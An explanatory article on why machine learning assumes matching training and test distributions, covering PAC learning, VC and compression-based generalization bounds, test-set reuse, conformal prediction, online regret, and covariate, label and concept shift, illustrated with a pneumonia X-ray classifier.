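# Why machine learning assumes that training and test data match, and whether a trained model can gain capacity

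## What is assumed when a model is trained, and what capacity means

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the result is called a model. Most of the field relies on two simplifications. In theory, researchers assume that the examples a model handles after training come from the same source as its training examples, and in practice, they usually stop changing the model once training ends. Both simplifications cause trouble fairly often, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or a user asks about something that happened last week. Researchers have worked out what they can still guarantee about a model when the source changes, and they have developed methods for making a finished model more powerful. How much those methods add depends heavily on what "more powerful" means. The usual term for it, capacity,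 has at least three meanings.

### A classifier that reads X-rays

Suppose a hospital wants software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It has 10,000 old scans, each with a doctor's diagnosis. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the scan and $y$ is the diagnosis, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. The hospital trains the software on 8,000 examples, called the training set. It holds back the other 2,000, called the test set, to check the software on scans it was not trained on. In deployment, the hospital uses the software on new patients' scans, which do not yet have a diagnosis to compare with the result.

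The model is a function $f$ that takes in a scan and gives out 0 or 1. Grading it requires a loss, a number for how bad each answer is. The simplest loss charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, though a hospital might well want to charge more for a missed pneumonia than for a false alarm. The training error is the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

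Nobody needs this number for its own sake, since a doctor has already read those scans. The hospital cares about the patients still to come, and to talk about them the theory brings in a distribution $P$: the probabilities with which each possible pair of scan and verdict turns up. A model's risk is its average loss over that whole distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

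With the simple loss, the risk is just the chance that the model gets the next patient wrong.

Suppose that 70% of the hospital's scans show clear lungs, 20% show obvious pneumonia and 10% show faint pneumonia, and that the model errs on 1%, 5% and 40% of these respectively. Its risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 5.7%. At a clinic where the mix is 50%, 20% and 30%, the same model has a risk of 13.5%, even though its error rate on each kind of scan is unchanged. Risk depends on both the model and the distribution, so a figure for "the accuracy of the model" is incomplete without the distribution it was measured on.

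The hospital cannot compute the risk because it does not know $P$. It can compute the training error, but the learning program picked $f$ to make that error small, so it tends to be lower than the risk. The usual estimate of the risk is the error on the 2,000 held-back scans.

A learning program searches a set of functions called the hypothesis class, which contains every function the program could output. A very crude program might measure only the brightness of the lower lungs and report pneumonia whenever the brightness exceeds some threshold $t$. Its hypothesis class contains one function for each value of $t$. A neural network passes the image through layers of simple arithmetic that use numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Its hypothesis class contains every function that some setting of the weights would produce.

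### Independence and sameness

Using the 10,000 old scans to make predictions about the next patient relies on the assumption that training and test examples are "chosen independently from the same probability distribution as the population," as the textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* puts it. This assumption is commonly abbreviated as i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Either independence or identical distribution can fail while the other holds.

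Independence means that, once $P$ is known, knowing one example doesn't help in guessing another. Suppose the hospital's 8,000 training scans come from 800 patients with ten scans each. Each scan may follow $P$, but ten scans of one chest look much alike, so the amount of evidence in the set is closer to 800 examples' worth than to 8,000. In the extreme case, the set is one randomly chosen scan copied 8,000 times. Every copy follows $P$, so sameness holds, but the set contains information about only one patient. Dependence between the training and test sets causes a different problem, because a model can score well on the test by recognizing patients who appear in both.

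Sameness means that all examples, in training and in testing, are drawn from the same $P$. It fails if the hospital trains on its own scans and then sells the software to the clinic with more faint cases. The clinic's scans can still be independent of one another, but they come from a different distribution.

Independence makes an average over many examples settle near a fixed number, and a shared distribution makes that number the one the hospital wants to know. When independence is mildly violated, the usual remedy is to collect more data or to count patients instead of scans. When the data come from the wrong distribution, collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong risk.

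### Where the assumption came from

In 1971, the Soviet researchers Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the work that this mathematics goes back to. They asked when the frequencies in an independent sample come close to the true probabilities for a whole collection of events at once, which a learner needs to compare many candidate functions on the same data. Their answer involves a number now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. The brightness rule has VC dimension 1 because it can label any one scan either way, but given two scans it can never call the darker one pneumonia and the brighter one healthy. If the rule may also have an upper limit ("between $s$ and $t$"), the VC dimension rises to 2.

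Leslie Valiant, who came to the subject from the theory of efficient computation, asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) which concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. His learner receives examples of the concept drawn from a distribution that is "determined arbitrarily by nature" and unknown to the learner. It succeeds if the program it produces misses at most a small fraction of the concept's examples, measured under that same distribution.

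He illustrated the idea with an urn holding a very large number of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample says little about the rest. If there are only $S$ types, however, a modest sample will probably contain representatives of nearly all the marbles, whatever the proportions of the types may be. The reasoning is short. Suppose that after many draws the types not yet seen still make up at least 1% of the urn. Then every draw so far had at least a 1% chance of turning up a new type, and yet fewer than $S$ draws did so, which becomes very unlikely as the draws mount up. Valiant proved that

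$$2h(S + \ln h)$$

draws are enough to cover all but a fraction $1/h$ of the marbles, with a probability of failure below $1/h$. For ten types and $h = 100$ that comes to about 2,900 draws, for 99% coverage with better than 99% confidence. The urn may hold a million marbles or a billion, and the formula does not change. It does matter that the next marble comes out of the same urn.

The theory that grew out of this paper goes by the name of PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In the form that Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out, the learner sees labeled examples of both kinds and must output a hypothesis $h$ (a function now, no longer Valiant's number) such that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

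$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[h(x) \neq f(x)\big] \leq \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the true rule and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of the inputs. The $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample, and the $\varepsilon$ for rare cases that the sample never contained. The 1984 model was stricter in some ways and looser in others. As Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out, Valiant's learner saw only positive examples, could ask whether any case of its choosing belonged to the concept, and had to avoid false positives altogether. They show that this changes which classes are learnable: everything learnable in Valiant's model is PAC learnable, and some PAC-learnable classes are not learnable in his. Both versions measure success on the distribution that supplied the examples.

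When training and test examples come from the same distribution, the learner doesn't have to know or assume anything about what that distribution looks like. Ernest Davis's *Review of Probably Approximate Correct, by Leslie Valiant* illustrates this with a learner that tries to work out what a mammal is from a sample of animals. If 99.9% of the mammals sampled are platypuses and echidnas, the learner will probably conclude that mammals lay eggs. By the PAC standard this is a good answer, because the test draws from the same distribution, and nearly every mammal in it does lay eggs. The guarantee covers only that distribution, so it doesn't apply when someone uses the egg-laying rule in an ordinary zoo. Servedio defends this restriction as common sense about learning in general, since an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah may find the knowledge useless in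 a rain forest.

Valiant later called this premise the Invariance Assumption. The context in which someone applies a generalization must not differ fundamentally from the one in which they made it. Valiant (2013) writes in *Probably Approximately Correct*, a book for general readers, that one should not expect good generalization if the world suddenly changes.

Assuming that training and test data match raises the problem of induction, David Hume's point that past experience never logically proves anything about the future. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recommends PAC learning to anyone interested in that problem, and states the premise that future points come from the same distribution as past ones. The philosopher Strevens notes that assuming such a regularity already assumes some uniformity in nature, and that a version of Hume's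 problem remains even then.

### Does a dataset have a distribution?

The hospital has a list of 10,000 scans but has never seen a distribution, so it is fair to ask what the word refers to. Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, doubts that the answer is obvious, because saying that data come from a distribution seems to presuppose a stable random process, like a coin-tossing device that nobody adjusts while the sample is collected. He repeats a question he heard from Peter Grünwald, whether Tolstoy's writings come from a probability distribution. One can model *War and Peace* as a chain in which each item depends on the previous two, and find that using the previous three works better and that using four adds little. It is much less clear what it would mean to find the true distribution of Tolstoy's writings.

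One solution is to treat the probabilities as a description of somebody's beliefs. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti took this view and replaced "i.i.d." with "exchangeability". A set of examples is exchangeable for a person if shuffling their order would not change the probabilities that person assigns. In Corfield's account, a follower of de Finetti could regard the training data as exchangeable, and the test data too, but not the two sets mixed together. For example, a radiologist might regard the scans from each of two hospitals as exchangeable, but not the combined set.

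A second difficulty is that whether training and test data match depends on which inputs are recorded. Corfield imagines images of digits in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training set and 20% of the test set. If that pixel has no bearing on which digit is shown, dropping it may remove the difference between the two sets. Adding an input can also create a difference. If the date of each X-ray is included, tomorrow's scans will differ from every scan in the training set, because none of those has tomorrow's date. With enough detail in the inputs, training and test conditions always differ. Assuming that they match therefore means judging that the omitted details do not matter, which requires knowledge of lungs and scanners that the 10,000 scans alone cannot provide.

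### The frozen model

The PAC definition also makes the other simplification, that learning stops when training ends. The learner receives a sample and outputs one hypothesis, and the guarantee applies only to that hypothesis. In standard practice, too, developers fix the weights after training and use them for every later input. The X-ray model processes its millionth scan exactly as it would have on its first day, even if it has misclassified the same rare condition a hundred times in between.

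This is also true of an ordinary chatbot. Its language model can use a fact that the user mentioned ten minutes ago because the earlier conversation is part of its input, but its weights have not changed. Unless the software saves the text, the fact is unavailable in the next conversation. Developers can train the model further and release the result, but this is a different function with a different risk.

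Freezing a model makes sense under the i.i.d. assumption, because a model that did well on the test set will keep doing well while the distribution stays the same, and there is little reason to change it. But if the distribution changes, a frozen model's risk changes with it, and the model does not adapt.

### Three things called capacity

Capacity is what a model could do at best. In one sense, it means the size and richness of a network's hypothesis class, which is the set of functions the network can represent as its weights vary. Zhao (2026) calls this expressive capacity in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, and asks which functions a deep network can approximate efficiently. The VC dimension is one measure of it. Strictly speaking, a frozen model has no range of functions, since it is a single function. A larger class means that more functions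 are available to it if training resumes. A rich class does not ensure a good model, and Zhao treats as separate questions whether training finds a useful function in the class and whether that function does well beyond the training sample.

Capacity can also mean the amount of computation used for one answer. A plain, fully connected network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight each time it runs, so a network with 100 million weights does about 200 million operations per scan, whether the scan is easy or hard.

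Finally, capacity can mean the information available to the system when it answers, which consists of the input and any records or tools it can consult. Facts stored in the weights during training belong under functions, since they are part of what the network computes.

These can vary separately, as three changes to the X-ray software show.

To enlarge only the range of functions, the engineers replace the second half of the network with eight alternatives, each the same size as the original, and add a switch that sends each scan through one of them. This design is called a mixture of experts. The network can now process different kinds of scan differently, so the hypothesis class grows. The switch adds a little computation per scan, but the rest is unchanged because only one of the eight alternatives runs. The software still receives only the scan as input.

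To increase only the computation, they leave the network unchanged and run it fifty times on each scan, rotating the image by a tiny random angle each time, and take a majority vote. This takes fifty times as much computation, but the network can represent only the same functions as before and receives no new information about the patient. The vote may still correct some errors, particularly on scans where the network's answer changes from one rotation to another.

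Increasing the information alone requires a more specific setup. Suppose the model takes a scan and a fixed-length notes field as input, and was trained on some patients with notes and some with an empty field. The hospital has been leaving the field empty and now starts to fill it in. The weights and the number of operations stay the same, because the network processes the whole field either way. But the model's answer can now depend on a lung operation the patient had in March, which no amount of computation could have extracted from a scan that doesn't show it.

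Methods in actual use usually change more than one kind of capacity at once. A system that looks up documents has to read them, so it gains information but also uses more computation, and a network with more weights usually needs more computation to run. If such a system improves, we can identify which kind of capacity was responsible only by holding the others fixed, for instance by giving the old model the same extra computation without the documents.

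## How matching distributions turn training error into a guarantee

The hospital can compute its model's training error, but it wants to know the risk. If past and future examples come independently from one distribution, a short proof limits how far apart the two can be. The proof starts with a single function not fitted to the data, then adds a correction for the learning program's search.

### One function, fixed in advance

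Suppose we choose a function $f$ before seeing any of the $n$ examples, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Let $D_i = \ell(f(x_i), y_i) - R(f)$ be the amount by which the loss on example $i$ exceeds the risk. The average of the $D_i$ is then $\hat{R}(f) - R(f)$, the gap between training error and risk.

The proof uses sameness in its first line. Example $i$ comes from $P$, and $R(f)$ is the average loss over that same $P$, so

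$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] = 0 \qquad \text{(sameness)}$$

If the examples came from the clinic with more faint cases while $R(f)$ referred to the hospital, $D_i$ would average 7.8 percentage points (13.5% minus 5.7%) instead of zero.

Now pick any $s > 0$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives

$$\Pr\big[\hat{R}(f) - R(f) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(D_1 + \dots + D_n)}\big]$$

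and the expectation on the right splits into one factor per example:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(D_1 + \dots + D_n)}\big] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{sD_i}\big] \qquad \text{(independence)}$$

This line fails for $n$ copies of one scan, because the $D_i$ are then all equal and never cancel. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ when $D_i$ has mean zero and a range of length 1. Substituting that and choosing $s = 4\varepsilon$ leaves $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the probability:

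$$\Pr\big[|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$, the chance of an unlucky sample, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a gap of at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 1.4 percentage points.

This guarantee applies to a held-out test set because the hospital chooses its model before testing it on the held-out scans. With 2,000 of these scans, the gap is at most 3.0 percentage points with 95% confidence, so a model that errs on 6% of them has a risk between 3% and 9%. Halving that margin takes four times as many scans. The guarantee covers only the average error, so the model could still fail on every scan of some rare kind.

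### Choosing among many functions

The same formula does not apply to the training error. As Sutherland (2025) explains in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, the learned function depends on all of the training examples, so its losses on them are no longer independent.

*Fundamentals of Learning* (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives the example of students who guess at random on a test of ten questions with four options each. One student's expected score is 25%, but the expected top score is about 47% among 10 students and about 73% among 1,000. On new questions, the top scorer's expected score is 25% again. A learning program that tries many functions and keeps the one with the lowest training error benefits from the same kind of luck.

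The standard remedy is to prove that no function in the hypothesis class $H$ has a large gap. Then it doesn't matter which one the program picks, or how. If $H$ is finite, the chance that at least one function has a large gap is no more than the sum of the separate chances. This is called the union bound, and it holds whether or not the events are independent:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } f \in H \text{ has } |\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

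Solving for $\varepsilon$ as before, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every function in $H$ satisfies

$$|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a million functions, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is about 3.0 points. This is only about double the gap for a single function, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the class size. A billion functions would give 3.5 points. Kakade's *Concentration and ERM* derives a second guarantee from the same formula. The function with the lowest training error has a risk at most two gaps above that of the best function in the class, or about 6 points for a million functions.

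The union bound is usually loose because it adds up the functions' chances of failing as if no two ever failed together. The formula is also loose for other reasons. If the guessing students take a 100-question test, the best of 1,000 scores about 40% on average. That is a gain of 15 points from luck, while the formula allows for 23.

The guarantee is much tighter if the learned function makes no training errors at all. A function with risk above $\varepsilon$ gets each example right with probability below $1 - \varepsilon$ (sameness again), and gets all $n$ right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ (independence again). A union bound over the bad functions then gives a risk of at most

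$$\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

which for a million functions and 10,000 examples is 0.17%. The textbook section *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses this formula to compare two classes of rules over 30 yes-or-no questions. If the rule has the form "all of these answers are yes and all of those are no", 752 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence. If the rule may be any function of the 30 answers, the formula calls for about 14.9 billion examples, almost fourteen times the number of possible inputs.

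### Infinite classes and large networks

The union bound is useless for the brightness rule, because there are infinitely many thresholds. But most of them are interchangeable. On $n$ scans of different brightness, all that matters is which two scans the threshold falls between, so the class can produce only $n + 1$ different sets of answers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of functions with this number of labelings. In the version that lecture slides from Georgia Tech give, the gap is at most

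$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\ln\frac{4\,m_H(2n)}{\delta}}$$

where $m_H(2n)$ is the largest number of labelings that the class can produce on $2n$ points. The $2n$ comes from a step that compares the training set with a second, imaginary sample of the same size.

The VC dimension $d$ controls this count. Up to $d$ points, the number of labelings can double with each point added. Beyond $d$ points, it never exceeds $n^d + 1$. The logarithm in the formula then grows roughly like $d \ln n$, while the denominator grows like $n$, so the gap goes to zero as $n$ grows. A class with infinite VC dimension has no such guarantee.

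For the brightness rule, with $d = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the formula gives 10.7 points. That is a loose bound for a rule with one adjustable number, and the bound is looser for larger classes. A linear perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Its VC dimension equals its number of parameters, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes. With 10,000 examples, the formula passes 100% at about 126 parameters. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because every possible error rate satisfies it.

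Counting functions doesn't give a useful guarantee for modern networks. Every network on a computer belongs to a finite class, since its weights occupy a fixed number of bits. A network of 100 megabytes has $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings of those bits. Sutherland calculates that the union bound then requires 28 billion examples to guarantee, with only 50% confidence, that the learned network's error is within 20 percentage points of the best network's. The union bound treats the errors of two networks as unrelated, even if the networks differ by only 0.00001 in one weight.

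A sharper calculation of the same kind would not help much. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one. Ordinary networks, with unchanged training settings, still fitted the training set perfectly, but their error on test images was 90%, the rate for guessing among ten categories. A bound that depends only on the network's architecture and the number of examples must also hold for this run, so it cannot guarantee a gap of less than 90 points between training and test error, even for the same network trained on the true labels.

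*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment is evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If training could reach only a few simple functions, it should have left many training errors on random labels, but it left almost none. The networks also did well on real labels without penalties that push them toward simpler settings, so those penalties don't explain their success. Zhao concludes that an informative bound must use something besides the architecture, such as the size of the trained weights, the geometry of the data or how far the network can be compressed.

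Compression has produced the most concrete results for language models. The idea comes from a variant of the union bound that Kakade calls the Occam's razor bound. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each function $f$ a share $\delta_f$ of the failure probability $\delta$, with larger shares for functions that have shorter descriptions. The bound on the gap for $f$ is then $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_f)/(2n)}$, whatever the size of the class. If a function whose description takes $b$ bits gets a share of $\delta/2^b$, the bound is vacuous unless the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example, so a useful guarantee depends on how small a file can hold the trained network.

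Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first such bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. Their method needed extreme compression, and the compressed models wrote poor text. It also counted whole documents as examples, because the words within a document are far from independent. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and Amos replaced independence with a weaker condition on how each prediction error relates to the text before it. They could then count tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, which far outnumber documents. This gave bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, at a compression mild enough to leave its text readable. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduced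 a compression scheme based on self-generated training data. Its bounds improve as models grow, because the compressed size grows more slowly than the number of parameters. All of these bounds still apply only to error on the distribution that supplied the training text.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The University of British Columbia slides also describe the simplest way for learning to fail, in which an adversary flips every label in the training set and uses the result as the test set. A model with no training errors then gets every test example wrong. Without some link between the two sets, we can't use training error to predict test error.

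Matching distributions alone don't guarantee accurate predictions, though. Suppose the inputs are strings of 30 bits, all equally likely in training and in testing, and each string's correct label was chosen by a separate coin toss. After 10,000 examples, the learner has seen at most 10,000 of about 1.07 billion strings. The test string is almost certainly new, and its coin toss is independent of everything in the training set, so every learning method has an expected accuracy of at most 50.001%. This is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem, usually credited to David Wolpert, which states that all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labeling, so a method that beats guessing on some labelings must do worse than guessing on others.

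This doesn't contradict the union bound. The training error of a learner with a million functions will still be within 3.0 points of its risk, but on coin-toss labels both will be close to 50%. A learner that allows every possible function can reach zero training error, but the bound is vacuous for that class. So the i.i.d. assumption makes training error a reliable estimate of risk for a limited class, but that error will be low only if the class also contains a function close to the true rule. Whether it does depends on the problem and can't be proved from assumptions about sampling.

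### Using one test set many times

The 1.4-point guarantee applies to one function, fixed before anyone looked at the test set. In practice, teams test a model, adjust it and test again. If a team instead fixed 1,000 models in advance and tested them all on the hospital's 2,000 held-back scans, a union bound would raise the gap from 3.0 to 5.1 points, which is tolerable.

Feedback makes this worse, because each new model can depend on earlier scores and therefore on the test set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of machine learning competitions, where competitors can submit models repeatedly and see each score. Even if a team learns only whether each model beat its previous best, there are two possible next models after the first test, four after the second, and about $2^{1000}$ in all over 1,000 rounds. A union bound over all of these allows a gap of up to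 42 points. A dishonest team could exploit this feedback by submitting random guesses, keeping those that happened to score above 50%, and combining them by majority vote. The combination would look accurate on that test set but do no better than guessing on new data.

Researchers have looked for this effect in real benchmarks and mostly not found it. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions, where one test set produces a public ranking throughout the competition and a second, used only once, decides the winner. They compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles that researchers had used heavily for more than five years. Miller's group built a new test set using the original procedure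 and ran models from the public leaderboard on it. They found no sign that the models had adapted to the old questions, which agrees with the results of similar reconstructions of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and MNIST.

Miller attributes part of this resilience to similarity between models. Many models tested on a benchmark make nearly the same predictions, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. The union bound doesn't account for this overlap. The competitors were also trying to build good models rather than game the score, so these findings offer no reassurance about published test scores that people have a strong incentive to exploit.

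### Exchangeability and regret

De Finetti's exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. data. It requires only that the order of the examples doesn't affect their joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes a second ace less likely.

Conformal prediction uses exchangeability to give a guarantee that needs no hypothesis class. Suppose the X-ray model gives a probability for each diagnosis. For 999 held-back scans, the hospital records how much probability the model gave to the wrong diagnosis, and sorts these error scores from lowest to highest. If the next patient is exchangeable with those 999, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so with probability at least 95% it is no higher than the 950th recorded score. The software can therefore list every diagnosis that,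 if correct, would have an error score no higher than that, and the list will include the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time. On a difficult scan it may list both diagnoses, which reflects the model's uncertainty but gives little help in choosing between them.

Exchangeability is not much weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, however. It still implies that every example has the same distribution, so it fails at the clinic too. De Finetti also proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution had been picked at random once and every example then drawn from it independently. A learner who doesn't know $P$ is already in much the same position. According to Nouretdinov, Vovk and colleagues (2001), in *Pattern Recognition and Density Estimation Under the General I.i.d. Assumption*, the i.i.d. assumption alone is often enough to predict labels and quantities when no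 input repeats, but not to estimate the distribution.

Online learning drops the distribution altogether. The learner predicts a label, sees the correct one, and moves on to the next input, and an adversary may choose the whole sequence. Nobody can promise few mistakes under those conditions, so the theory bounds the regret:

$$\text{regret} = \text{learner's total loss} - \min_{f \in H}\,\text{total loss of } f$$

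The learner is competing with the best single function in the class, which one can identify only in hindsight.

Hedge, a method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, gives every function a weight. In each round it follows a function picked at random in proportion to the weights, then reduces the weight of every function that was wrong. With the best choice of reduction, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln|H|}$, as long as the adversary fixes each label before the random pick. For a million functions and 10,000 rounds, the best reduction is about 10% per mistake, and the bound is 263 mistakes, or 2.6 per hundred rounds. This is close to the 3.0 points of the i.i.d. bound, which contains the same logarithm of $|H|$.

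The bound compares the learner with the best fixed function, so a learner can satisfy it and still make many mistakes. Suppose a new scanner after round 5,000 reverses the relation between brightness and disease, so that every rule in the class that was right before is now wrong. The best fixed function may then make 5,000 mistakes, and a learner that makes 5,263 satisfies the bound. The learner must also receive the correct answer after every round and keep adjusting its weights, which a frozen model does not do.

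### Is matching always best?

The i.i.d. bound shows that matching distributions are enough for a guarantee, but the best training data sometimes come from a distribution other than the test distribution.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, give the example of a history exam with 90% European and 10% Chinese questions. The two subjects are equally hard, and the error in each is proportional to one over the hours spent on it. With 100 hours split 90 to 10, the expected error is 0.9/90 + 0.1/10, or 2.0%. With a split of 75 to 25, it is 0.9/75 + 0.1/25, or 1.6%. The last few hours of European history reduce the error very little, so some of them are better spent on Chinese history. The advantage depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the error is proportional to one over the square root of the hours, the best split is about 81 to 19, and the expected error drops only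 from 12.65% to 12.29%.

The learning method in an example like this is fixed, so the failure might come from the learner rather than from the matched data. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) removes that objection by allowing the best efficient learner for each training distribution. A learner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper shows that if one-way functions exist, there are problems that an efficient learner can solve when trained on a different distribution, but that none can solve when trained on the test distribution. One-way functions are easy to compute, but no efficient program can reverse them. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography relies on them.

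The construction hides a key in a few of the examples. It starts with a family of functions, one for each secret key of, say, 128 bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function's labels quickly, but without it no efficient program can distinguish them from coin tosses. Such families exist if one-way functions do. The construction then changes the labels of 128 special inputs, so that the first label is the first bit of the key, the second is the second bit, and so on.

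If the training examples come only from the special inputs, the learner needs about 700 random draws on average to see all of them. It can then read off the key and label every input correctly. If training and test inputs are both drawn uniformly from all $2^{128}$ strings, the learner will practically never see a special input, so it does no better than guessing. The matched data contain enough information, but using it would take an infeasible amount of computation. By the formula for learners without training errors, fewer than 1,900 matched examples would be enough for 5% error with 99% confidence if the learner could search all $2^{128}$ keys for one that fits.

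A first version of the proof encodes the needed information in the probabilities of the training inputs. Pérez-Guijarro concedes that this "may appear somewhat artificial" because no efficient program could produce such samples. The version with the special inputs avoids that problem, but it depends on some examples being far more informative than others, and the paper leaves open whether more natural cases exist.

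*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived example. Each input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a hidden selection of them. Some labels are wrong at random. When all inputs are equally likely, no single bit is correlated with the label, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method can find the selection. If each bit is instead +1 with probability 98%, a row of 50 bits contains one −1 on average. When a row contains exactly one −1, the label shows whether that bit is in the selection, unless the label is one of the wrong ones.

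A small neural network was trained by standard methods on a product of 25 bits out of 50. Half the training rows were lopsided in this way and half were uniform, and the network learned to label uniform rows. It failed when trained on either kind of row alone. Unlike in the proof with the special inputs, nobody had to plant the answer in the labels, and the same training distribution works whichever bits the hidden rule uses. Choosing that distribution does require knowing what kind of rule to look for, so a hospital that trains on the wrong patients by accident has no reason to expect the same benefit.

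## What can be guaranteed when the test distribution is different

Suppose the training examples come from a distribution $P$ and the test examples from a different distribution $Q$. If nothing links the two, no guarantee is possible, as the example of the label-flipping adversary showed. Some guarantees therefore require that only one part of the distribution changes. Others apply when the learner also receives a batch of unlabeled test inputs, and in the more recent of these it can also decline to answer.

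### Which part of the distribution changes

The probability of a scan $x$ together with a diagnosis $y$ splits into two factors, in either order:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ differs between training and testing, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. This happens if a care home uses the hospital's software and its patients are older, but any given scan still points to the same diagnosis.

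In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. During a flu epidemic more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on a scan as it did before. An ambiguous scan is now more likely to indicate pneumonia, however. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 60% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy lungs. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 40% probability of having pneumonia. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, that probability is 72%.

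In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, in 2017 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so a reading of 135/85 now counted as high. A program trained on the old diagnoses would misclassify such readings, and unlabeled data could not reveal the error, because the new definition did not change the readings.

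### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift, we can sometimes calculate the test risk from training data alone. Suppose 90% of the training patients are young and 10% are old, and the model errs on 2% of the young and 20% of the old. Its risk on the training distribution is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If half the patients in deployment are old, the model's risk there is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20%, or 11%.

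To recover the 11% from training examples, we multiply each example's loss by an importance weight (unrelated to the weights inside a network):

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

If $L(x)$ is the model's average loss on patients of type $x$, then

$$R_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,w(x)\,L(x)$$

and the right side is an average over the training distribution. The step relies on covariate shift, because $L(x)$ must be the same in both places. Young patients get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and old patients get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Among 1,000 training patients we expect 18 errors on the young and 20 on the old. The weighted total is 18 × 0.56 + 20 × 5 = 110, or 11% of 1,000.

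The weighted estimate is noisier than a plain average, because it depends heavily on 100 old patients. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which here gives 360. The rule assumes that losses vary equally in both groups. In this example the errors are concentrated among the old patients, who also have the large weights, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 200 deployment patients. If just 1% of the training patients were old, their weight would be 50, and by the rule of thumb 1,000 examples would count as about 40.

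If the training set contains no old patients, the method fails, because their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero and there are no losses to multiply by it. The young patients contribute 1 percentage point to the deployment risk, and the old ones could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so we know only that the risk is between 1% and 51%.

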